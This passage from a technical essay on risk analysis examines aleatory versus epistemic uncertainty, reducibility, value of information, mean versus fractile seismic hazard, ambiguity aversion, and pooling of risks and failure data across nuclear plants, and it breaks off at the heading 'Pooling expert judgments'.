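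The definition is attractive because it avoids the question of whether chance exists in the world. For example, a simulation that started from the position and stress of every large body of rock might predict the date of the next large earthquake on a fault, but getting those measurements could require dismantling the planet. Alternatively, microscopic quantum events might affect the date, which would make it partly a matter of objective chance. A hazard analyst doesn't know which is true, but it makes no difference to her work because nobody can predict the date either way. She can treat the timing as aleatory and study things she can measure, such as the ground under the site.

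Her label would be wrong for some other people. Sensors that detect an earthquake's first waves can give a distant city a short warning, so for someone deciding whether to stop a train, part of the uncertainty about timing is reducible.

### What "feasible" depends on

Money and time are the most obvious limits on data collection. A laboratory could test every steel beam in a production lot if someone paid for it, but a regulator who must decide next spring can't wait for thirty more years of accident records. Instruments are another limit, since an ultrasonic probe can't find cracks below a certain size. Some data are obtainable but unethical to collect. For example, no ethics committee should allow researchers to deliberately infect people to learn how large a dose of a dangerous virus causes disease.

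Sometimes a measurement destroys the thing the analyst wants to know about. An explosive valve can fire only once, so testing it uses it up. Engineers can fire other valves from the same batch, which reduces uncertainty about the batch's failure rate but does not show whether the valve in the plant will work.

An analyst can also be wrong about what is feasible. Before seismologists corrected the earthquake catalog for the Greek valley, they could easily have taken all the scatter between earthquakes for chance. We should therefore distinguish whether the analyst sees a way to reduce an uncertainty, which is a fact about her, from whether a way exists with the means available. To make the second question precise, we need to specify the acquisition class, which is the set of data-gathering methods taken to be available. Whether the data would be worth their cost is a separate question and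 depends on the decision.

### A lost record, a filmed die and a first launch

Suppose someone tossed a coin a century ago and left no trace of the result. The coin landed on one particular side, so our uncertainty is pure ignorance, but the working definition classifies it as aleatory because no data can reduce it.

This can cause mistakes in a risk assessment, even if it seems harmless for an old coin toss. Suppose the two-rate plant is new, and its yearly accident probability is 0.02 or 0.18 depending on which of two suppliers made a sealed component. A fire destroyed the purchase records, nobody can open the component without ruining it, and the regulator must decide today on a ten-year license. Nobody can reduce the uncertainty about the supplier before the decision, so it counts as aleatory. But the supplier is the same in all ten years. If an analyst draws a new supplier for each simulated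 year because the uncertainty is labeled aleatory, the calculated probability of ten years without an accident is 0.35 instead of 0.48. An analyst therefore can't use reducibility to determine which unknowns are shared between years.

One remedy is to record the two properties separately. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025) compares ways of describing uncertainty in systems that combine software and machinery. It presents a scheme called PSUM, which has one entry for whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic and another for whether it is fully reducible, partially reducible or irreducible. An analyst could enter the unknown supplier as epistemic and irreducible.

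A thrown die raises the opposite problem. Most people at a gambling table treat the throw as chance, but someone with a high-speed camera and a fast computer might be able to narrow the six faces to two before the die stops, raising the chance of a correct guess from 1/6 to 1/2. If the house takes bets until the die stops, part of the uncertainty is epistemic for the person with the camera, and all of it is aleatory for everyone else. If betting closes before the throw, all of it is aleatory for everyone, because the film comes too late to inform a bet. This makes more sense if the label describes a person's situation before a decision rather than the die itself.

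The definition does better with events that have no repeats. Engineers can collect data that reduce the uncertainty about a new rocket's first launch, even though there are no earlier launches from which to calculate a failure rate. They can fire the engine on a test stand, put the tanks under pressure and ask a second team to check the software.

### What counts as more data

Machine learning researchers also tend to define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, but they disagree about what "reducible" means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict even in toy examples.

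When a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however many points she collects. One school counts that error as aleatory because more data can't remove it while she uses a straight line, and another counts it as epistemic because she could fit a curve instead. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) reply in *JUCAL* that the conflict disappears with a sufficiently flexible model, such as a large neural network. That seems right for the straight line, but even a flexible model can't use information it hasn't been given.

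Chatbots are a harder case because they can ask for information. If a user wants to know when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. Applying an argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Kirchhof and colleagues say the uncertainty is epistemic as long as the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, becomes aleatory when it stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if it finds another question to ask.

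Heiss and colleagues still think reducibility could be a useful definition, because researchers can measure what happens when they add data. In their version, more training observations reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each case reduces aleatory uncertainty. But they point out that this depends on what counts as an observation. If a hospital measures its patients more often, the uncertainty this removes was aleatory if each patient is one observation, because the extra measurements are then new features, but epistemic if each measurement is an observation.

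They also tested the idea on six text-classification tasks. With larger training sets, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell in all six tasks for one type of ensemble and in five for another, while their estimate of aleatory uncertainty rose on average. They call these experiments far too limited. The experiments added only more texts for the same tasks, so they can't show what happens when the missing information isn't in such texts.

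### Young's two-region example

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the missing information does lie elsewhere. It has two regions, A and B, and works as follows:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. This is the hidden bit.
2. Every observation in region A is a new fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the hidden bit.
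3. Every observation in region B equals the hidden bit.
4. All the training data come from region A, and the question is what an observation in region B will be.

Someone with a million observations from region A can do no better than 50% on this question, the same as someone with none, but a single observation from region B is enough to answer it. Seismologists would be in a similar position if the shaking from large earthquakes depended on something that can't be learned from recordings of small ones.

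The result also holds when region B is noisy. Suppose observations there match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. Data from region A are still useless, while each observation from region B helps. The uncertainty that comes from not knowing the hidden bit starts at 0.53 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. It falls to an average of 0.21 bits after one observation from region B and 0.12 after two.

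Region B also does not have to be completely absent from the training data. If one observation in 10,000 comes from there, a data set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Collecting more of the same data would eventually resolve the question, but few people would have the budget to collect enough.

Young concludes that reducibility belongs to an uncertainty together with an acquisition class, and divides uncertainty into three classes:

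- **Aleatory uncertainty** would remain even if someone knew the hidden fact.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** goes away with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** goes away only if the data come from somewhere else.

In the noise-free example, all the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible. In practice, the three classes do not quite cover every case. For example, the identity of the sealed component's supplier is a fixed fact, but no source available before the licensing decision would reveal it.

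### Why "epistemic" can't have both of its usual meanings

The example also shows that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the common definition. The measure is mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one unknown would reduce the uncertainty about another. Machine learning researchers use it to divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty left if the hidden fact were known + mutual information between the hidden fact and the answer

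They call the first part aleatory and the second epistemic. This resembles the earlier division of variance for the two-rate plant, but it uses entropy instead of variance.

In the noise-free example, the total uncertainty is one bit. Under the measure, all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty left. But under the definition, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, and here more data would remove none. The total is therefore entirely aleatory under the definition, which contradicts the measure.

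Young rejects the obvious reply that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, arguing that this abandons the definition as stated because it makes the definition depend on which data are allowed. If all data are allowed, including the hidden bit, the definition merely repeats the measure. Young also argues that researchers follow the narrow reading in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the kind they already have, and researchers often validate a new estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the data set grows.

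The proof is simple and its conclusion is limited. The measure and the definition can agree when the training data cover everything the question depends on, and Young does not claim to be the first to distinguish ignorance from reducibility. The mutual information, like the division of variance, also depends on what the model includes as a hidden fact. But the proof shows that the two meanings are not interchangeable, which matters most when people use a system in conditions unlike those of its training data.

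The numbers that working systems produce may be less closely related to either meaning. A standard method is to train several neural networks separately and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Young did this with eight networks on the 90% version of the example. Their disagreement was about 0.33 bits early in training and had fallen to 0.0005 by the end, although the correct figure was 0.53 throughout. The best forecast without data from region B is 50%, so the networks' forecasts converged as they learned to give it. An engineer who relied on their agreement would have concluded that almost nothing was left to learn.

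### Observations that increase epistemic uncertainty

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that data can remove has the odd consequence that some data increase it. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. An engineer wants to know whether the first pump is on. Checking the second would tell her nothing about the first, so the mutual information between their states is zero. Then an indicator light shows that exactly one pump is on. She is still 50% confident that the first is on, but checking the second would now tell her for certain, so the mutual information has risen to one bit.

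This is Young's example with pumps in place of abstract bits. The light left the engineer no less certain about the first pump, but it made her existing uncertainty reducible by checking the second. An increase in epistemic uncertainty can therefore be an improvement.

Adding ordinary data can have a similar effect. Young simulated two processes that behave identically where the training data are drawn but differ at the point of interest. When the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information between the identity of the process and the answer increased by about a quarter. The absolute amounts were small, but the increase was consistent across ten sets of runs.

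Total uncertainty, by contrast, can't increase on average with new data if the analyst updates by the rules of probability, although a particular result may increase it. For example, an accident in the two-rate plant's first year raises the variance for the second year from 0.09 to about 0.137. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore define reducibility as the expected reduction in uncertainty over the data that a given collection policy might produce.

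### Reducible by what, and for which question

The two-rate plant with the pump seal illustrates this in an ordinary assessment. Next year's total variance is 0.09, and how much of it the analyst can expect to remove depends on what she can find out about the plant's rate and the seal before making her forecast.

| Data available before the forecast | Expected reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
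| Ten years of old accident records | 0.0033 |
| Unlimited accident records | 0.0064 |
| Inspection of next year's seal | 0.0100 |
| Unlimited accident records and the inspection | 0.0200 |

If accident records are the usual source of data, we can apply Young's three classes using variance in place of entropy. The sample-reducible part is 0.0064, and adding the inspection removes another 0.0136, which is mechanism-reducible. The remaining 0.07 is aleatory in this model.

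These figures depend on the evidence the analyst already has and on the question she is asking. Once she has read ten years of accident records, she has already learned about half of what she could learn from such records. If she instead wanted to know the share of years with accidents over many thousands of years, inspecting one seal would hardly help, but a long enough accident record would remove nearly all the uncertainty.

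Once the question, the evidence and the acquisition class are fixed, any remaining disagreement about how reducible an uncertainty is is about the plant. The inspection is informative only if defective seals cause accidents, which plant staff can find out. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise distinguish the true expected reduction in uncertainty, which depends on the process that generates the data, from an analyst's estimate of it, which depends on her model. They add that the true expected reduction also depends on how the analyst measures errors and learns from data.

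Young proposes a statistical test for one such claim, that more data from the same source can't reduce epistemic uncertainty. The test rejects the claim if that uncertainty clearly falls as data accumulate. In simulations, it rejected the claim in all ten runs where the claim was false and in none of the ten where it was true. However, researchers must know the set of possible processes in advance, and failing to detect a fall is only weak evidence for the claim, since the uncertainty might be falling too slowly to notice.

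None of this makes one acquisition class the correct one. The plant's operator can inspect the seal, while an outside critic may have only the published accident records. Even if they agree on every fact about the plant, both can be right when the operator calls the uncertainty about the seal's condition reducible and the critic calls it irreducible.

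## Whether an expected-utility decision maker needs the distinction

The operator who can inspect the seal also has to decide how to protect the plant. Suppose an accident next year would cost $100 million, and a $4 million safeguard would certainly prevent it. Decision theorists usually advise people to maximize expected utility. To do this, the operator assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. It isn't obvious that she also needs to know how much of her uncertainty is aleatory and how much is epistemic.

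### One choice and one exposure

If she knew that the accident probability under option *a* was θ, the expected utility of that option would be

θ *u*(*a*, accident) + (1 − θ) *u*(*a*, no accident)

She doesn't know θ, so she averages this expression over her distribution *p*(θ). The utilities don't depend on θ, so they come out of the integral:

EU(*a*) = *u*(*a*, accident) ∫ θ *p*(θ) dθ + *u*(*a*, no accident) ∫ (1 − θ) *p*(θ) dθ

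The first integral is the mean of θ and the second is one minus the mean, so the distribution affects expected utility only through its mean. With more than two outcomes, only the mean probability of each outcome affects expected utility in the same way.

The operator should therefore make the same decision at the two-rate plant as at the plant with a known accident probability of 0.10. If utility equals money, her expected loss without the safeguard is 10 at either plant, so she should pay 4 for it. She should buy it whenever her mean accident probability is above 0.04.

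The National Research Council's panel illustrated the result with a coin. Before the toss, the uncertainty about heads is aleatory. After the toss, while the coin is still hidden, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, but a rational person should accept the same bets as before.

However, once the coin has been tossed, someone could offer the bettor a look at it before she picks a side. If she can win or lose 10 at even odds, the bet is worth 0 on average without the look and 10 with it. Before the toss, no such look was possible. The proof covers only a single choice about a single exposure, with no further information available and with utility that depends only on the outcome.

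### Information before the choice

Suppose the operator of the two-rate plant can learn its true rate before she decides about the safeguard. If the rate is 0.02, she will go without it and expect to lose 2. If the rate is 0.18, she will buy it for 4. Her average cost is 3 instead of 4, so learning the rate is worth 1. At the plant with a known probability of 0.10, there is no rate to learn, so a study to find it would be worth nothing.

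Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend this calculation to engineers who want to know which uncertainties matter. In the notation used here, the value of learning θ is

V = E[max EU(*a* | θ)] − max E[EU(*a* | θ)]

where each maximum is over the available options. The operator chooses after learning θ in the first term and before learning it in the second. The value can't be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

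The value of learning the rate also depends on the price of the safeguard. It would be 4 if the safeguard cost 10, but zero if it cost 1, because she would buy it at either rate, or if it cost 20, because she would never buy it. Straub and colleagues give the example of choosing among three possible sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository, where some uncertain factors may greatly affect the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years without affecting which site is best.

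Reducing uncertainty is therefore different from improving a decision, as the pump seal shows. For each kind of data, the table compares the variance the operator can expect it to remove with its value to her before she decides about next year's safeguard.

| Data available before the choice | Expected reduction in variance | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of old accident records | 0.0033 | 0 |
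| Unlimited accident records | 0.0064 | 1 |
| Inspection of next year's seal | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Unlimited accident records and the inspection | 0.0200 | 1.6 |

Inspecting the seal removes more variance than unlimited accident records do, but the inspection alone is worth nothing. Even a sound seal leaves the accident probability at 0.05, so she would buy the safeguard anyway. Ten years without an accident would leave it at about 0.043, which is also too high to go without the safeguard. With both unlimited records and the inspection, there is a 40% chance she finds a low rate and a sound seal, in which case the accident probability is zero and she saves the full 4.

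Straub and colleagues use the labels to simplify such calculations. They treat the largest future load on a protective system as aleatory because nobody can learn it in advance. They average the losses over that load first, then calculate the value of learning each epistemic input. They warn that this is not always valid. It works if utility is proportional to money, but if a large loss would bankrupt the company, the analyst has to average the utilities instead.

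Information about an aleatory event would also be valuable if anyone could supply it. Someone who could foresee whether the accident will happen could save the operator 3.6 on average at either plant, because she would then buy the safeguard only in the one case in ten where she needed it.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites a 2013 paper by Vicki Bier and Shi-Woei Lin for the claim that the distinction matters for decisions. Its example is a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. If a decision is hard because officials don't know something that research could reveal, such as the false-alarm rate, they may want to do the research first, if time and money allow. If the decision is hard because even a well-understood detector sometimes gives a false alarm, the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent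 one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the labels can't replace the calculation. Research on an epistemic uncertainty may be worth nothing, as with the ten years of accident records, and a better detector may be worth buying whether or not officials know how often the old one fails.

### Estimates that may change after the choice

Information that arrives after a decision can also matter. The National Research Council's panel relied on a 1995 study by Daniele Veneziano, which considers whether the mean hazard is likely to change during a project's lifetime. If the mean will stay about the same, the decision should depend only on its present value, but if it may change, the decision should also depend on how it might fluctuate.

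The panel explained this with the problem of retrofitting. If a new study raises the estimated hazard at a finished plant above the regulator's limit, the owner has to pay for expensive alterations. If the estimate falls, the owner gains little, because the plant is already built. An owner who expects the estimate to change may therefore want to build in extra strength from the start.

At the site with a 10% probability of an active fault, the yearly probability of strong shaking is 0.01 if the fault exists and zero if it doesn't, so the mean is 0.001. Suppose the regulator will order a retrofit costing 200 if the estimate ever exceeds 0.002, and that enough extra strength to avoid a retrofit would cost 10 during construction. If geologists are about to dig a trench that will show whether the fault exists, there is a 10% chance of a retrofit, for an expected cost of 20, so the extra strength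 is worth buying just to avoid the retrofit. If nobody plans to investigate, only strong shaking would reveal the fault. The chance of that in a 20-year lifetime is about 2%, and the expected retrofit cost is less than 4.

The epistemic uncertainty today is the same in both cases. As the panel stressed, the decision here depends on how much of that uncertainty people may resolve while the plant is in use, not on the total amount. This is still an expected-utility calculation, with the cost of a retrofit included among the outcomes.

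The panel thought that forecasting changes in the mean hazard would be too demanding, even for critical facilities. It suggested that analysts instead calculate a separate mean hazard for each expert and use the differences between experts as a rough substitute. It called this approach "not entirely satisfactory" because it implies that new evidence may prove one of the present experts right.

A decision can also cover several exposures, such as ten years of operation. The means are still enough if total utility is the sum of the utilities for each year. If a second accident would do more or less additional harm than the first, the operator also needs the joint probabilities of accidents in different years.

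### Regulating by the mean or by a fractile

Seismologists have argued for years about whether regulators should rely on the mean hazard. A hazard study normally uses a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are rival models or parameter values, each with a weight. Every path through the tree gives its own hazard curve, so a regulator who wants one design level has to reduce the curves to a single number.

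Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single number should always prefer the mean to a fractile. They said this was consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva place Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer (2005) among the scientists who instead describe the hazard by its percentiles, and call the two approaches "irreconcilable". Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) write in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* that designers may allow for epistemic uncertainty by using the mean hazard curve or the 84th fractile.

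Unlikely branches can dominate the mean, which is one reason to distrust it. If an analyst gives 1% of the weight to a model whose hazard is 100 times as high as the others', the mean roughly doubles while the median stays the same. This happened on a large scale in the rival studies by Lawrence Livermore and the Electric Power Research Institute. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report that Cornell compared the two in 1992 and found broadly similar medians, but the Livermore study had wider fractiles and therefore much higher means.

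An expected-utility maximizer should accept this sensitivity if the weights really are her probabilities, because a 1% chance of a hazard 100 times as high is a serious risk. But it's less clear that the weights are probabilities. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that the branches are ever both mutually exclusive and exhaustive, as the rules of probability require. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is an obstacle only for someone who thinks a branch represents its model as true.

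Marzocchi and colleagues object to the mean with an example about two boys. Tim has two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up about 54% of the time in the long run. If every toss uses the same unknown coin, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. They conclude that a logic tree is like the unknown coin, so the mean hazard is not the true hazard and represents the distribution no better than the median or the mode.

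They are right that the mean does not describe the long-run record, which matters when seismologists test a hazard model. But for a bet on the next toss, 0.54 is the correct probability in both versions. The example is therefore no reason for a regulator to replace the mean with the median when deciding about one exposure.

Another problem with fractiles is that they depend on how the analyst labels the uncertainty, which can change how much a regulator spends. Suppose strong shaking at the site with the suspected fault would cost 10,000. The expected loss for next year is 10 whether the analyst suspects a fault or assumes random earthquakes. A regulator who used the 95th percentile would spend up to 100 on protection for the year if the analyst suspected a fault, but only up to 10 if the analyst assumed random earthquakes. If she used the median, she would spend nothing in the first case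 and up to 10 in the second.

SSHAC told analysts to put uncertainties in the proper category, partly because users sometimes prefer the median hazard for its stability. The National Research Council's panel replied that SSHAC had not given a clear rationale for preferring it. The panel concluded that any decision based on fractiles depends on an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much epistemic uncertainty to include in the models.

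Engineers usually design for a level of shaking with a chosen return period, such as 10,000 years. Bommer and Scherbaum think that averaging the levels from different models may be more rational than averaging the models' probabilities, given how engineers use the results. Suppose that two equally weighted models put the level at 0.2 g and 0.6 g. The average level is 0.4 g. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a level of about 0.45 g, if each probability is inversely proportional to the square of the acceleration. But the average level also depends on how the analyst labels the difference between the models. An analyst who represented it as chance would have only one hazard curve, and her answer would be about 0.45 g.

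Regulators might still favor a high fractile as a safety margin, but engineers already build margins into the structures. Bommer (2022), in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, points out that a 2007 earthquake exceeded the design accelerations at all seven units of Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant without loss of containment. A regulator who wants more protection can require a larger margin directly or set a stricter limit on the mean, and neither depends on how the analyst divided the uncertainty.

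An analyst who uses the mean still has to account for both kinds of uncertainty. Jon Ake of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that failing to capture epistemic uncertainty properly may bias the mean. Omitting aleatory uncertainty also causes errors. Bommer and Abrahamson say newer studies give higher design motions mainly because older ones neglected the scatter in ground motion or artificially reduced its influence.

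### Ellsberg's urns

One possible defense of high fractiles is that it is reasonable to dislike acting on an unknown probability. Expected-utility theory doesn't allow for this dislike, but many people seem to have it. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you correctly name the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

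Many people don't mind which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. If you prefer a bet on red from the known urn, your probability for red from the unknown urn must be less than one half. The same is true for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, but later experiments have often found the same pattern, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

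Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a way to represent it in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). (Other theories use intervals of probability.) Their decision maker first calculates the expected utility of an option for each possible θ, as before. She then applies a function φ to each result before averaging over θ:

V(*a*) = ∫ φ(EU(*a* | θ)) *p*(θ) dθ

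If φ is a straight line, she makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer. If its slope decreases as expected utility rises, a value of θ that lowers expected utility counts for more than one that raises it by the same amount, so she is averse to ambiguity.

For example, let φ(*x*) = −e^(−*x*/10), with utility still equal to money. At the plant with a known accident probability, the operator would pay up to 10 for the safeguard. At the two-rate plant, her expected utility without it is −2 or −18, depending on the rate, and she would pay up to 12.9. If the safeguard cost 12, she would buy it only for the two-rate plant. She therefore needs the distinction even for a single choice about a single exposure with no further information.

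### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a bettor can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to choose her color. Her chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. In the smooth model, this randomized bet is also worth the same as a bet on the known urn, but the coin toss is a useful hedge. The plant's operator can't hedge this way, because she can't toss a coin to decide whether an accident will hurt her or help her.

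A more serious objection is that ambiguity aversion can lead people to refuse free information. Ellsberg described another urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose someone with these preferences is about to bet on "black or yellow" when a friend offers to tell her whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, and she still prefers red to black, she will switch to red. Accepting the information would therefore commit her to "red or yellow", which she now thinks is the worse bet. If she foresees this, she might pay her friend not to tell her.

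I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer never has reason to refuse free information. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to several absurd results, including such refusals. They suggest that people who make these choices are misapplying a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it.

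Defenders of ambiguity aversion can avoid the problem by changing the assumptions about how people revise their beliefs. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) developed rules that keep a person to her original plan, so she still bets on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. But her choice between red and black then depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though she knows it isn't.

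An ambiguity-averse operator also has to decide which unknown facts to include in θ. The following table shows how much she would pay for the safeguard under the same four models of the plant.

| Unknown facts in the model | Highest price she would pay |
|---|---|
| None, only the average probability of 0.10 | 10 |
| The plant's rate | 12.9 |
| The plant's rate and next year's seal | 28.1 |
| Everything that determines whether an accident happens | 77.0 |

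An expected-utility maximizer would pay up to 10 under any of the models, because they all give the same forecast for next year. The ambiguity-averse operator would pay nearly eight times as much under the most detailed model as under the simplest.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji could answer that an analyst isn't free to choose among these models for the operator. In their theory, *p*(θ) represents how the decision maker would bet on which probabilities are correct, so her preferences determine what she treats as ambiguous. This makes the division a fact about the operator rather than the plant. Two operators who agreed on every forecast could still pay different amounts for the same safeguard because they divided their uncertainty differently.

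## Why the split matters for learning and for pooling

An expected-utility maximizer avoids that problem, because only the mean accident probability affects her choice about next year's safeguard. But she probably plans to run the plant for more than a year, and a company or regulator may be responsible for a hundred plants. The mean alone is not enough to forecast what happens over many exposures.

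The two-rate plant and the plant with a known accident probability of 0.10 have the same forecast for next year. Over ten years, however, the probability of at least one accident is about 52% at the two-rate plant and about 65% at the other.

### A hundred plants with one unknown rate

A company has 100 plants of the same design and doesn't know whether the design gives them all an accident rate of 0.02 or all a rate of 0.18. The expected number of accidents next year is 10, the same as if every plant had a known probability of 0.10. But the actual number will probably be close to either 2 or 18.

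To calculate the spread, let *Yᵢ* be 1 if plant *i* has an accident and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be the total for *n* plants. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counting each pair in both orders:

Var(*N*) = Σ Var(*Yᵢ*) + Σ Cov(*Yᵢ*, *Yⱼ*), with *i* ≠ *j* in the second sum

Let *m* be the mean of the unknown rate θ and *v* its variance. Each plant has an accident with probability *m*, so each variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Given θ, the plants are independent, and two particular plants both have accidents with probability θ². The average of θ² is *m*² + *v*, and subtracting *m*² leaves a covariance of *v*. There are *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so

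Var(*N*) = *n m*(1 − *m*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*v*

For the company's plants, the variance is 100 × 0.09 + 9,900 × 0.0064 = 72.36, so the standard deviation is about 8.5 accidents. If every plant had a known probability of 0.10, *v* would be zero and the standard deviation would be 3. The second term is zero for a single plant, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of plants. With 100 plants, the probability of 20 or more accidents in a year is about 17% if they share the unknown rate and about 0.2% if they don't.

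### Learning from one year

The variance *v* also determines how much an operator learns from one year at her plant. As calculated earlier, an accident at the two-rate plant raises her probability of another next year from 0.10 to 0.164, because it makes her 90% confident of the high rate. A clean year is weaker evidence. It lowers her confidence in the high rate from 50% to about 46%, and her probability of an accident to about 0.093. In general,

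P(accident next year | accident this year) = *m* + *v*/*m*

P(accident next year | clean year) = *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*)

At the known plant, *v* is zero, so the probability stays at 0.10.

If all 100 plants share the unknown rate, an operator learns as much about it from an accident at another plant as from one at her own. Four accidents across the 100 plants in the first year would favor the low rate over the high one by about 4,000 to 1. So although the shared rate makes the first year's total very hard to forecast, the company will almost certainly know the rate after that year.

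### Pooling risks

Insurers rely on independent losses averaging out. If each accident costs $100 million, an insurer covering the 100 plants should expect to pay $10 million per plant. If the accident probability is known, the standard deviation of the average payment per plant is $3 million, and it would fall to $0.3 million with 10,000 plants. If the plants share an unknown accident probability, the standard deviation is $8.5 million with 100 plants and stays above $8 million however many plants the insurer adds. An insurer covering 100 plants with enough money for 19 accidents would run out in about one year in 500 if the probability is known, but has a 17% chance of running out next year if it is unknown.

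Pooling can work for epistemic uncertainty as well as aleatory uncertainty, depending on what the plants share. If each plant has its own unknown rate, 0.02 or 0.18, because of the ground it stands on, and these rates are independent, next year's losses average out exactly as they would with a known probability of 0.10. This holds even though the insurer knows no more about each rate than before.

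Plants can also share aleatory uncertainty. Suppose that calm and stormy years are equally likely, and that every plant has an accident probability of 0.02 in a calm year and 0.18 in a stormy one. Most analysts would call next year's weather aleatory, yet the standard deviation of the number of accidents next year is again 8.5.

| What determines the accident probability | At least one accident at a given plant in ten years | Standard deviation for 100 plants, one year | Standard deviation for 100 plants, ten years | Next year's probability after an accident at this plant | Next year's probability after an accident at another plant |
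|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unknown, always 0.10 | 65% | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each plant's own ground | 52% | 3.0 | 12.1 | 0.164 | 0.10 |
| Each year's weather | 65% | 8.5 | 26.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The design of all the plants | 52% | 8.5 | 80.5 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

All four rows have the same probability of an accident at a given plant next year, and the same expected total of 100 accidents in ten years. An insurer who faces stormy years can save money in calm ones, although the ten-year total still varies more than it would with independent losses. Saving helps much less against a bad design, because accidents are then frequent every year. The insurer's best protection is to learn the rate from the first year's accidents and adjust the premium.

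### Pooling data

Reactor analysts often pool records from many plants because a single plant has few failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its training lecture that pooling increases confidence in the estimate for the population of plants, but not necessarily in the estimate for the plant under study.

In the lecture's industry-wide data from 2015, for example, emergency diesel generators failed in about 0.28% of trials. The generators for station blackouts, which the lecture lists separately, failed in 12 of 419 trials, or about 2.9%. An analyst who merged the two groups would get 226 failures in 75,871 trials, or 0.30%, with very little apparent uncertainty. At that rate, the blackout generators should have failed about once in 419 trials. Failure rates for pumps differ even more. Service water pumps failed twice in about 16 million hours, while standby pumps failed 48 times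 in about 440,000 hours of first-hour operation, a rate roughly 900 times as high.

Analysts can treat each plant's rate as a draw from a population of rates, estimate that population from the industry's records, and then update on the plant's own record. They then don't have to choose between merging all the records and using only one plant's. Suppose the industry's records establish that half of all plants have a rate of 0.02 and half have a rate of 0.18. The population average is then 0.10, with almost no uncertainty, but an operator still doesn't know which rate her plant has. If her plant has gone ten years without an accident, its raw accident frequency is zero. Combining that record with the population gives a 0.043 probability of an accident next year, the same as in the safeguard example.

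This calculation assumes that the plants are exchangeable before anyone looks at their records. If her plant is the only one on soft ground, the population may be a poor guide to it.

Rocket engineers have had trouble with this kind of assumption. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, explains that few component records reflect the vibration, noise and heat of a launch, so analysts took failure rates from gentler conditions and multiplied them by stress factors that nobody had properly validated. Compared with the eventual launch record, their predictions typically understated the probability of failure, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Some analysts now start from the record of whole launch vehicles. Guarro considers a failure probability of 1% to 10% per mission a defensible starting range for a typical medium or heavy US vehicle,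 and finds it much harder to give such a range for a check valve or a circuit board.

### Pooling expert judgments

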